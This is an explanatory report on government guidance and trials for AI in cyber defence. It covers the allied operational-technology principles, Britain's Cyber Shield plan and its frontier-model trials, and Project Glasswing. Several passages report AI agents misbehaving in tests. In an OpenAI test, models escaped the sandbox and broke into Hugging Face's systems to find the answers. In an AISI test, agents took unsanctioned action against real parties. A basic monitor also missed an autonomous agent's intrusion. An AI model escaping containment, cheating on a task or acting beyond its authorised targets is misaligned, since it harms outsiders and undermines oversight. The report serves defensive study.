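The most detailed official advice on using AI near the machinery of power plants and waterworks came from nine security agencies in seven countries, which published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. The American presidential orders gave no such advice. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also handles cyber security, wrote the document with the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, five technology and security companies, and some Australian infrastructure operators also contributed.

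Most of this voluntary guidance covers how to add AI to operational technology without causing an accident or giving attackers a new way in, which is closer to NIST's "Secure" than to "Defend". A small part covers using AI to detect intruders.

### Which AI the agencies accept at each level

The agencies describe an industrial network using the Purdue model, a common way to group equipment into layers, from the machinery up to the company's offices. The table summarizes the AI uses they list for each layer, and the last column shows which could help against an attacker.

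| Level | Equipment | AI uses | Help against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual behavior | Indirectly |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state | Possibly |
| 2 | Control screens for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment faults | Possibly |
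| 3 | Systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators | Rarely |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, and comparing plant and office data to detect threats | Yes, in part |

CISA and its partners say that predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. At a water utility, for example, a small model inside a pump controller might flag an odd motor current, and a language model at head office might read a month of maintenance logs. Idaho National Laboratory found much the same division in US electric utilities. CISA and its partners are describing normal practice and do not forbid a language model at level 3.

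Among the listed uses of AI, threat detection appears by name only at the business levels. A detector at a lower level could also notice tampering, since a pump that an intruder has sped up may look like a faulty one. The list does not include finding or fixing flaws in the software that controllers run.

The agencies are firmest about safety, by which they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control systems. A language model can invent a plausible sensor reading, and its answers vary, but a system that shuts down a boiler at a set pressure has to do so every time.

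A language model could still summarize an incident for the engineer who makes the decision. The agencies' position on smaller models is less clear. Their list for level 1 includes keeping a process in a "known safe state", which sounds like a safety decision. Perhaps they expect a small model to help keep the process within its limits while conventional safety equipment with fixed rules can still shut the process down, but they do not say so.

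### Why a plant is harder than an office

Control equipment often has to act within a fixed time. Suppose a controller must open a relief valve within 200 milliseconds of a pressure spike, and it relies on a model in a distant data center that usually answers in 100 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds. A delay that a chatbot user would hardly notice could burst a pipe at the plant. The agencies note that timing limits vary a lot between sectors and matter most when AI helps control the process.

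Mistakes in industrial control systems are also harder to undo than office mistakes such as deleting a file. A utility cannot recall over-chlorinated water once it has reached customers. When AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them.

Many plants rely on old equipment with little computing power and no standard data format. Suppliers use different protocols, and operators separate the plant's network from the office network. All this makes good training data hard to collect. Data on dangerous situations is especially hard to capture, so a model may be trained least on the conditions in which operators need it most.

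Models also "drift", meaning they become less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. If a utility replaces an old pump with an efficient one that draws less current, a detector trained on the old pump may keep raising false alarms. Engineers could make it less sensitive, but then it might miss real tampering. Retraining it on new readings is better, and the agencies recommend regular updates. But they also warn about corrupted training data. An intruder who changes the readings slowly enough could cause the retrained detector to treat tampering as normal.

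### The four principles

**Understand AI.** The agencies set out ten kinds of risk, including poor data, false alarms, and decisions that nobody can explain. They also warn that operators who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses and forget how to run the equipment by hand. They suggest training operators to check AI against other evidence. If a model classifies a bearing as healthy, for example, a technician can measure its vibration or temperature, or listen to it.

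CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They give a fictional example in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection never use more than 80% of the network's capacity. If the AI cannot meet these conditions, the company has a reason not to buy it.

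The second principle also covers data and suppliers. Network diagrams and descriptions of safety logic stay useful to attackers for years, so operators should avoid giving sensitive data to models that outsiders host. Some new industrial devices have built-in AI and may need an internet connection, so the agencies want buyers to ask what AI a product contains, where the model runs, whether it works offline and how to turn it off.

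The allied agencies say senior managers, engineers and security staff should agree on who is responsible for the AI. Operators should try it first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in the working plant. Technical standards offer limited help because most international AI standards are for office systems.

**Build in oversight and a way to fall back.** People remain responsible for physical safety, and operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. A water utility could follow this advice as follows:

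1. The plant network sends copies of pump readings one way, to a storage area that staff can audit.
2. An AI model reads the copies and predicts that a pump will fail.
3. An engineer checks the prediction against another sensor and, if it seems right, schedules a repair through the usual process.
4. If the model's performance falls below a set threshold, the utility goes back to conventional automation or manual operation.

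In this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the model can still give the engineer bad advice but cannot send commands to the pumps. The drawback is that the AI cannot stop an attack on the pumps either.

Human oversight also has limits. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. The pump detector described earlier raised about 29 false alarms a day. If the utility has one real fault a month, its operators see roughly 870 false alarms for each real fault, so requiring human approval does little unless the detector is also accurate.

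The engineering advice is sensible, but the agencies report no trials and do not show that operators who followed the principles had fewer accidents or caught more intruders. Under the four stages used for the US documents, the defensive uses of AI in this guidance count only as "mentioned".

### What the allies published in 2026

Allied agencies began publishing advice about frontier models soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Two days after the announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told software developers to consider using such models to strengthen code before release. It also gave more traditional advice, which was to connect fewer systems to the internet, use several layers of protection, and "patch everyday". New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice two weeks later in *The implications of Frontier AI models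 for cyber defence* (2026), which also presents checking code as the main defensive use of these models.

By April 30 there was some evidence that AI could help defenders find vulnerabilities. Mozilla had reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by Mythos Preview. The Australian Signals Directorate cited this as proof that defensive uses were "already delivering results". But a small water utility usually lacks the source code, skilled developers and fast way to send updates that a browser maker has.

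The fullest allied list of defensive uses came on May 27, in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. CISA and the NSA were not among the partners. The suggested uses cover all five defensive jobs:

- Finding flaws: scanning code for errors in its logic that ordinary scanners miss, and working out how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses.
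- Fixing them: deciding which updates to install first and recommending safer settings.
- Detecting intrusions: spotting unusual traffic and sorting alerts for analysts.
- Responding: assembling logs into an account of the attack, proposing ways to contain it, and handling several incidents at once.
- Keeping services running: planning the order in which to restore systems, checking them before they go back into use, and looking for failures that could spread.

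The guidance's list of uses does not include writing software repairs, which DARPA's contestants had automated. The guidance illustrates the uses with three invented scenarios but gives no test results. ASD tells buyers to run their own tests, because suppliers' claims and demonstrations are not enough to show that a tool works.

ASD also said frontier models should add to existing tools and run inside "fit-for-purpose security software that constrains, tests and governs" the models. It said an AI tool should act on its own only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. ASD was especially wary of poorly governed tools that can start actions in operational systems.

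In June, Australia went beyond suggestion by adding three entries on defensive AI to its Information Security Manual, a catalog of security measures. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the entries state that suitable AI models "are used" to help detect incidents, assess vulnerabilities and test software. The article treats this as a requirement, but organizations select the manual's measures and adapt them to their own risks. The article also does not define "suitable", so a purpose-built detector might qualify as easily as a frontier model.

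The leaders of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned on June 22 in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would change both attack and defense within months. They urged organizations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behavior and respond faster. But their five "practical actions" are all familiar measures, such as faster patching and stricter control of who can log in, and none involves using AI.

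Canada's advice is similar but gives more attention to essential services. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, recommends "AI-native defences", such as AI agents that help security teams deal with phishing. It also recommends replacing detectors that recognize known attacks with ones that notice unusual behavior. Its specific advice for infrastructure operators is to prepare for long periods cut off from outside networks, and it names no AI tool for protecting industrial equipment. In a separate primer on securing AI, the Centre judged that frontier AI currently helps attackers more than defenders.

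Several other allied documents are only about protecting AI systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* announces guidance on AI agents from all five countries. The Centre's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* describes guidance on AI systems and their supply chains that France's cyber security agency wrote and Canada joined.

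The Australian Signals Directorate's July guidance for governments, infrastructure operators and large companies is mainly about attackers' use of AI. Only two of its recommendations involve using AI for defense, one to check an organization's own code and the other to study logs and look for weaknesses in internet-facing services. Neither mentions control systems.

### Whether defenders need the strongest models

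Australian government departments "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to a federal advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. NCSC-NZ used almost the same words for New Zealand's departments, and both advisories put established security measures first.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gave a technical reason why weaker models could be enough. It wrote that the "harness", the software that gives models tasks, connects them to tools and checks their answers, can matter as much as the model, and that a good harness with mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. ASD based this on published benchmark scores, including those from CyberGym, and did not report a trial of its own. It had consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI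 and named products from all four as examples, though its conclusion does not obviously favor the two that sell the strongest models.

Governments wanted access to those models anyway. In early June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, from about 50 organizations to about 200. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the Australian government would gain access and that the new members included power and water organizations. Canada got access through its Cyber Centre, and the minister responsible said it would help test systems and protect infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. Neither government has published test results.

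About two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Information Age described this as Australia losing access to the company's most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after another two weeks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate advised company boards to consider the risk of relying on AI providers, including foreign control over them. The episode supports the December guidance's fallback rule, because a foreign government's order, like a technical fault, can make a defensive tool unavailable.

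### Whether the caution and the enthusiasm fit together

The two sets of advice are mostly compatible because they usually concern AI used in different places and with different powers. A manufacturer can ask a frontier model to search a pump controller's source code in its own office. If the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer loses an hour but no pump stops. If the flaw is real, the manufacturer can write a fix and test it on a spare controller, and the utility can install it during planned maintenance without ever connecting the plant to the model.

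Giving AI more freedom inside a plant increases the risk. In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) described an OpenAI test in which models were given hacking problems to solve. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the usual safeguards. ASD still called AI agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advised organizations to start with low-risk tasks and increase the agents' freedom gradually.

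Advice to patch quickly conflicts with the need to keep industrial control systems running. Canada advises organizations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, and ASD wants them to patch daily. That may be reasonable for a web server, but an untested update to a turbine controller could cause an outage. The Five Eyes leaders acknowledge that operational systems have long update cycles, but they offer little help beyond telling leaders to set priorities. ASD's July guidance partly resolves the problem by reserving the fastest patching for services exposed to the internet. Operators can wait longer to update a well-isolated controller, although isolation does not remove the flaw.

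If an intruder's AI acts in seconds during an attack, a human may approve the response too late. ASD's rule on reversible actions allows some automation, even in a plant. If nobody needs a supplier's remote login to run the equipment safely, a tool might cut off that login on its own, since staff can restore it in a minute, but the tool should not shut down a turbine without human approval.

Some in industry want more AI inside plants. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include measures to enable AI defenses in operational technology. The December guidance already allows small detectors near the machinery, so these measures need not contradict it, but they would if the defenses took control of equipment without a person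 involved.

Canada's advice to prepare for isolation also affects the choice of model, because an operator could lose access to a frontier model hosted elsewhere during an attack. A mid-tier language model on the operator's own computers could keep working, as a small on-site detector would, but a small utility would need the staff and equipment to maintain the language model.

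## Britain's Cyber Shield plan and its trials of frontier models

Britain helped write the cautious December 2025 principles on AI in industrial systems. A few months later it announced a much bolder plan, in which AI agents would find weaknesses, repair them and stop intruders across the country's essential services faster than people could. The government has tested only a small part of this plan, using general-purpose frontier models to look for flaws in its own code and cloud systems. The models found many real flaws at low cost, but staff still had to work out which findings mattered and get the flaws fixed.

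### Three uses and their risks

In spring 2026 the NCSC and AISI published a joint list of three ways defenders could use advanced AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. AISI had recently reported that AI agents were improving quickly at realistic attacks, and its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced the list as the defensive counterpart to that research.

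Hardening means finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of the NCSC's advice, AI tools can scan systems continuously, test whether a flaw is exploitable and map how an attacker might combine several. In early demonstrations, such tools have also written and applied patches on their own. The NCSC's examples included DARPA's contest and tools from Google and OpenAI.

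The main risk is that an organization finds many flaws but has no process for ranking and fixing them. The NCSC has warned that looking for flaws can then make security worse, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. If a hospital's two security specialists spent a month sorting through 400 AI-written reports, for example, they might fall behind on updates for flaws that criminals are already using. The NCSC considers those updates, and control over who can log in, more important for most organizations than hunting for unknown flaws.

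A language model can help detect intrusions by sorting alerts, keeping track of earlier events in an investigation and looking into anything suspicious, according to another summary, *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*. It can also set up honeypots, fake systems that honest staff have no reason to open. At a bank, a model might connect a clerk's 3 a.m. login with a strange password reset two weeks earlier, while a simple alarm would treat the two events as unrelated. If the model is wrong, analysts lose time or an intruder stays hidden for longer, but the bank's systems keep working.

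Automated response is riskier because the AI changes the network. A tool might cut off an infected computer, replace stolen passwords or block an internet address without waiting for a person. That saves time in a real attack, but a badly tuned tool can also disrupt a healthy system. For example, it might lock a hospital account for opening thousands of patient records in an hour, when the account belongs to the software that sends blood test results to the wards. Doctors would then be unable to see the results.

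Attackers have less to lose from such mistakes, since any machine their AI crashes belongs to someone else. This may be one reason the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders "can’t use AI in the same way attackers can".

None of the three uses is specifically about keeping a physical service running during an attack, though the Australian guidance that Britain joined in May did cover this.

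### From a speech to a plan

Security Minister Dan Jarvis outlined a national cyber shield in April 2026. In a May 27 lecture, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler described a "blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability" that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The capability would protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services.

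The NCSC published the details on July 7, in an article by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. The article describes a "test, iterate, scale" approach but gives no dates, as The Record noted in *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Keast-Butler's lecture gave the nearest thing to a timetable, a five-year period that would end in 2031.

The NCSC, working with the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, choosing areas where AI could help most quickly. It would later move to products that companies could sell widely.

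### How "red" and "blue" agents would work together

Security teams already use these colors. A red team attacks its own organization, with permission, to expose weak points, and a blue team defends it. Under Cyber Shield, AI agents would take on both roles and work within limits set by the system's owner, a government body or a regulator. At a water company, this might work as follows:

1. The company allows the red agent to test its billing website and staff logins, but not its pumps. The blue agent may lock accounts and block internet addresses, but needs approval to change software.
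2. The red agent discovers that a faulty password-reset page lets a stranger take over a contractor's account. It proves this on a test account.
3. The blue agent searches old logs for anyone who has already used the trick. It finds one suspicious reset and locks that account.
4. The blue agent drafts a repair, which an engineer checks and installs. The red agent tries the attack again and fails.
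5. The company's agents describe the flaw to agents at other utilities, which check whether their own login pages have it.

The NCSC wants agents to identify flaws and threats first and progress "towards automated remediation" later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. In the example, software would eventually take over the engineer's part in step 4. CPO Magazine also expected detection to come first, because current tools can already do it, and thought automatic responses to break-ins would take much longer.

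Red agents also have to stay within their limits, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### The six capabilities

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six capabilities that the NCSC considers necessary. The table matches each capability to a defensive job and adds the NCSC's aims, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* and Futurescot.

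| Capability | Aim | Defensive job |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Owners can trust agents to make safe changes to live systems | Needed for all |
| Federated agents | Agents answer to their own organization but cooperate securely with others | Needed for all |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Red and blue agents find and deal with flaws faster than people could | Finding and fixing flaws |
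| Coordinated detection and response | Agents share signs of an attack so that others can spot and contain it | Detecting and responding |
| National-level scanning | Automatic checks show which important British systems are exposed | Finding flaws |
| National-level mitigation | Automatic countrywide action, such as blocking malicious websites | Responding |

National scanning is the most familiar of these, and The Record notes that it already exists in some form. A scanner contacts a range of internet addresses, records which software responds, and checks the versions against a list of known flaws. Conventional software can do most of this, although AI might help decide which of 10,000 exposed systems to deal with first.

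Fully autonomous fixing doesn't exist yet. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions "present challenges which will need significant progress in research to unlock". One such challenge appeared in DARPA's contest, where a sizable share of the AI-written patches that passed automatic tests were still wrong.

Explainability is difficult for a similar reason. The NCSC wants system owners to authorize agents to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes", according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. A hospital manager approving such changes in advance needs to know what an agent will do in untested situations. A language model can give a convincing reason for locking an account, but that reason may not be what caused the action.

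"Federated" means there would be many agents under many owners instead of one national system. The agents would need a secure way to identify one another. Otherwise an attacker could pose as a power company's agent and send a false warning, and other companies' agents might cut off a harmless supplier.

It is less clear who would have final authority over the agents. The Record says the organizations that own the systems would control them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* says the agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under an individual organization's authority. The difference would matter to a water company that wanted to refuse a national block that would cut off the supplier maintaining its pumps.

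Mistakes also do more harm when mitigation is national. If one hospital's blue agent wrongly blocks the website where staff order medicines, they can phone the supplier instead. If a national system makes the same error, every hospital loses the website at once, and the supplier may not be able to handle all the calls. A national block therefore needs stronger evidence than a local one, or at least a quick way for anyone affected to undo it.

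Cyber Shield also has to fit with the December 2025 principles on operational technology, which limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Blue agents could follow this advice by acting only on office networks, user accounts and internet connections. They would go against it if they changed a turbine controller on their own, even to stop an attack.

### Would it stop the attacks that happen now?

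Security professionals mostly welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organizations were ready for it. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that British organizations commonly have weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and badly configured systems. He said much of what lets attackers in "isn’t a technical flaw an AI agent would flag".

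Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio pointed to old equipment and slow patching. An agent might write a fix in five minutes, but a server that a hospital can restart only on Sunday night may stay exposed for days. Adjei also thought public bodies and infrastructure operators might struggle to keep paying for AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on a national scanner's findings or whether they would "disappear into the abyss".

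SecurityWeek wrote that today's problems already have solutions, even if organizations neglect them, while Cyber Shield is for future attacks that have none. The NCSC had not yet seen a real-world attack that was autonomous from first break-in to final damage, but clearly expected one. On the day it published the plan, the government launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge with 60 founding signatories. They promised to make cybersecurity a board responsibility, join the NCSC's early-warning service and require basic protections from their suppliers.

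This is only a partial answer, because an agent can't repair a system that its owner doesn't know about. But Jepson's objection probably also underrates AI, because frontier models have found badly configured systems, including in AISI's own cloud.

### What "sovereign" means when the models are foreign

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, but intends to build it "in association or partnership with leading frontier AI capabilities". The companies that make the strongest models are American, so "sovereign" probably refers to British control over the agents' orders, the data about British networks, and decisions on whether to make a change, rather than to every part being British.

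Britain could control all of that and still lose access to the model. In June, the US blocked foreign use of two Anthropic models. If Britain's blue agents had depended on one of them, they would have stopped working or switched to a less thoroughly tested model. CPO Magazine also pointed out that the NCSC wants products it can spread widely, but developers have kept the least restricted versions of their strongest models in private testing.

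One precaution is to build agents that can run on several models, including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. How much this precaution helps depends on whether a slightly weaker model can do the job, and Britain's trials provide some evidence on this.

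### The trial in nine government organizations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the former science department, ran a month-long trial of frontier models in nine government organizations. The models had done very well in artificial tests, and GC3 wanted to see how they would perform on real systems. It published the results in a case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

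Teams met in person each week, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, to scan government code that was already public. British departments publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to. Because the code was public, the trial was easier to start, as teams could send the code to a model's developer with little further review. The work was also more urgent, since attackers can scan the same code with their own models.

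GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. The case study does not list every model they used, but it describes three methods, all of which divided the work into small steps.

One team passed each repository (a project's collection of code) through six AI stages called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage read and challenged the work of the one before. In one case, the system lowered its rating of a problem after finding a backup mechanism already in place. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the code was exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

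Another team first used conventional scanners, which look for known patterns such as a password left in the code, to produce a ranked list of leads. A model then read the source code using that list and standard catalogs of software weaknesses. Other AI agents worked out whether an attacker could combine several findings, and a last stage checked whether each finding was plausible. This hybrid system resembled those in DARPA's contest, except that the conventional software supplied the leads instead of testing the answers.

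A third department had already audited hundreds of its services. It turned the lessons into five "Claude Skills", reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's model, each for a different kind of problem. Any staff member could then run the same check on any repository.

The teams made 407 findings, which included ways to get past a login, expose data or run an attacker's commands on a government system. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) counts all of them as vulnerabilities, which slightly overstates the total because departments already knew about some of the problems and had other protections in place. GC3 reported that departments had fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

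### How one comment could run an attacker's commands

In the case study's most detailed example, an important government service had a dangerous flaw in an old automated job on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. These jobs handle routine tasks, such as testing a change or putting a new version into use.

Anyone could comment on a proposed change to the service's code, and a comment with a particular structure started the automatic job. GitHub's normal restrictions on changes proposed by unknown people didn't apply, because the comment rather than the proposed change had started the job. The job then copied text from the comment into its own settings and, in a later step, ran part of that text as a command.

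An outsider who wrote a command in the comment could therefore run it on the machine doing the job. From there, the attacker might steal the passwords and access tokens available to the job, approve changes or alter the code. None of the steps looks very alarming by itself. A reviewer has to follow the text from the comment to the command to see the danger, so a model that reads several files together can do better here than a scanner looking for one bad pattern.

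### Costs, false alarms and the choice of model

The nine organizations spent £13,000 on tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's work. That is about £32 per finding, excluding the wages of everyone who built the tools, checked the results and repaired the code. GC3 concluded that AI produces possible findings far faster than people can check them. Teams that chose their targets poorly wasted money on unimportant code, and teams that filtered their results too little left the checking to busy security staff.

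GC3 did not publish how many findings the models made before staff removed the false alarms, so readers cannot calculate what share staff rejected. For a small organization, that share could matter more than the £32. GC3 also did not report how many findings the conventional scanners would have made alone. CISA examined that question in its own pilot and found that AI sometimes added almost nothing, but the two trials are hard to compare without the same measure.

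According to GC3, how a team used a model mattered more than which model it chose. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence, and many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. This agrees with the Australian Signals Directorate's conclusion from benchmark scores. But GC3's trial was not a controlled comparison. The teams built different tools for different code, and the case study has no scores for individual models.

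Departments made repairs through their usual process. GC3 thought AI showed promise for repairs too, but it did not report a test of AI-written patches. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence for using AI to find vulnerabilities than for using it to fix them.

### From 407 findings to more than 1,300

Later announcements have much larger totals, which are easy to confuse with the first trial's. In October the government reported over 1,000 findings across two pilots. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cites GC3's case study, so the total probably includes the 407 findings, and about 600 or more came from the other pilot.

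The Cabinet Office also described its count inconsistently. It says in its summary that the pilots identified and addressed "over 1,000 vulnerabilities", but in the main text it says they helped identify and fix over a thousand "potential" ones. A potential vulnerability may turn out to be a false alarm or a problem that other protections already cover.

On December 1, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that AI had identified 1,300 flaws in 18 departments. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, calls the work Project Dromos. The 1,300 figure may be a later count from the same program, so adding the three figures would probably count many flaws more than once. The growth is also little evidence of whether the models improved, because twice as many departments took part as in the first trial.

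### AISI's test of its own cloud

In a similar test, AISI's engineers used several frontier models for two weeks to look for mistakes in the setup of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. They worked on a separate copy with no real data or users, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, but anything they found also applied to the real platform. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

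AISI tried three methods that needed increasing effort to set up:

- **Reading the code.** A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code.
- **Attacking alone.** An AI agent with a researcher's access tried to reach forbidden data in the copy.
- **Attacking with a person.** A security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

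Reading the code was the easiest method to start but needed the most human time. It produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs the engineers had made deliberately. In other cases, another part of the code already dealt with the problem, but the model had not checked. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could reliably tell which reports mattered.

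The other two methods gave clearer results, because an agent that reaches forbidden data has shown that a flaw exists. Both uncovered a flaw that let an ordinary user get into other users' work without those users doing anything. Exploiting it required five separate steps in the right order, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

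This suggests a way around GC3's problem with false alarms. A team can let a model try to exploit the flaws it finds in a safe copy of the system, then spend its own time mainly on the attacks that work. DARPA's contest similarly used crashes as proof that a flaw was real. But a small water company may have no copy of its systems, and a failed experiment on the real ones could interrupt service.

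The choice of model mattered somewhat more here than in GC3's account. Every model found something worth fixing, and AISI believes that any recent language model would help a defender. But only the most capable models chained several flaws together into a route to data they weren't allowed to see.

AISI's platform had two monitoring systems. The basic commercial one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while the more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on another user's access rights. An organization with only the basic product might therefore have no warning of an AI intruder. AISI tested conventional monitoring against an AI attacker, so the results don't show how well AI would detect attacks.

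### The October measures

On October 12, 2026, the government announced that it would extend the two pilots. GC3 had already planned a second phase with more departments, more models and "closed-source" code, which the public cannot see. This raises the question of sovereignty again, because a department that sends such code to a foreign company's model is showing that company how its systems work.

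The Cabinet Office reported that the pilots had helped detect possible threats as well as flaws, but it gave no figures for threat detection. Finding flaws is therefore the only one of the three uses on the spring list with published results from British government systems. Automatically fixing flaws and responding to attacks remain plans. Both published tests took place on government systems, not at a power company or a hospital.

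Most of the other October measures concern the dangers of AI. Ministers will consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that escape human control. They will also look at how organizations could report near misses. The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. These plans could also affect Cyber Shield, since its agents might cause such an incident.

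### The NCSC's December assessment

On December 1, Haigh published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It followed AISI's test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. Earlier networks of this kind contained a planted route for the attacker to find, but this one didn't. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two of the models beat it anyway.

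KBY Technologies reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Success in an attack this long depended on the choice of model, unlike in GC3's code scanning. Cyber Shield's red agents would have to find such attacks before a real intruder does, so Britain may need the strongest foreign models more than GC3's results suggest.

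The test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without the basic protections it recommends.

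The NCSC has three priorities for technical teams, none of which depends on defensive AI. It wants organizations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, remove or replace old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and strengthen the rest with measures such as better logins and tested backups. Systems that stay exposed to the internet should get updates within hours.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable attacking skill during 2027. If Keast-Butler's five-year target holds, Cyber Shield may not be fully working until 2031, so operators would face such attacks for up to four years with their existing defenses and whatever AI tools they can obtain and check themselves.

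## The June 2026 US executive order and the vulnerability clearinghouse

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed US agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get frontier models for defense. Britain's published trials of such models covered only government systems. The US order also created a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to coordinate the repair of flaws that AI finds. By late 2026, Gold Eagle was collecting and checking reports, but nobody had shown that it sped up repairs.

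### What changed in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave it to selected organizations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that more than 40 partners would use the model and that Anthropic had not originally trained it for security. Project Glasswing therefore applied a general model to security work, as NSM-25 had predicted for many government functions.

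The first partners used the model to scan their own code. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company announced the program's expansion on June 2, the day Trump signed the order.

It is hard to tell from that total how much better the model was than earlier ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model continued the upward trend on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and improved much more on simulated attacks with many steps.

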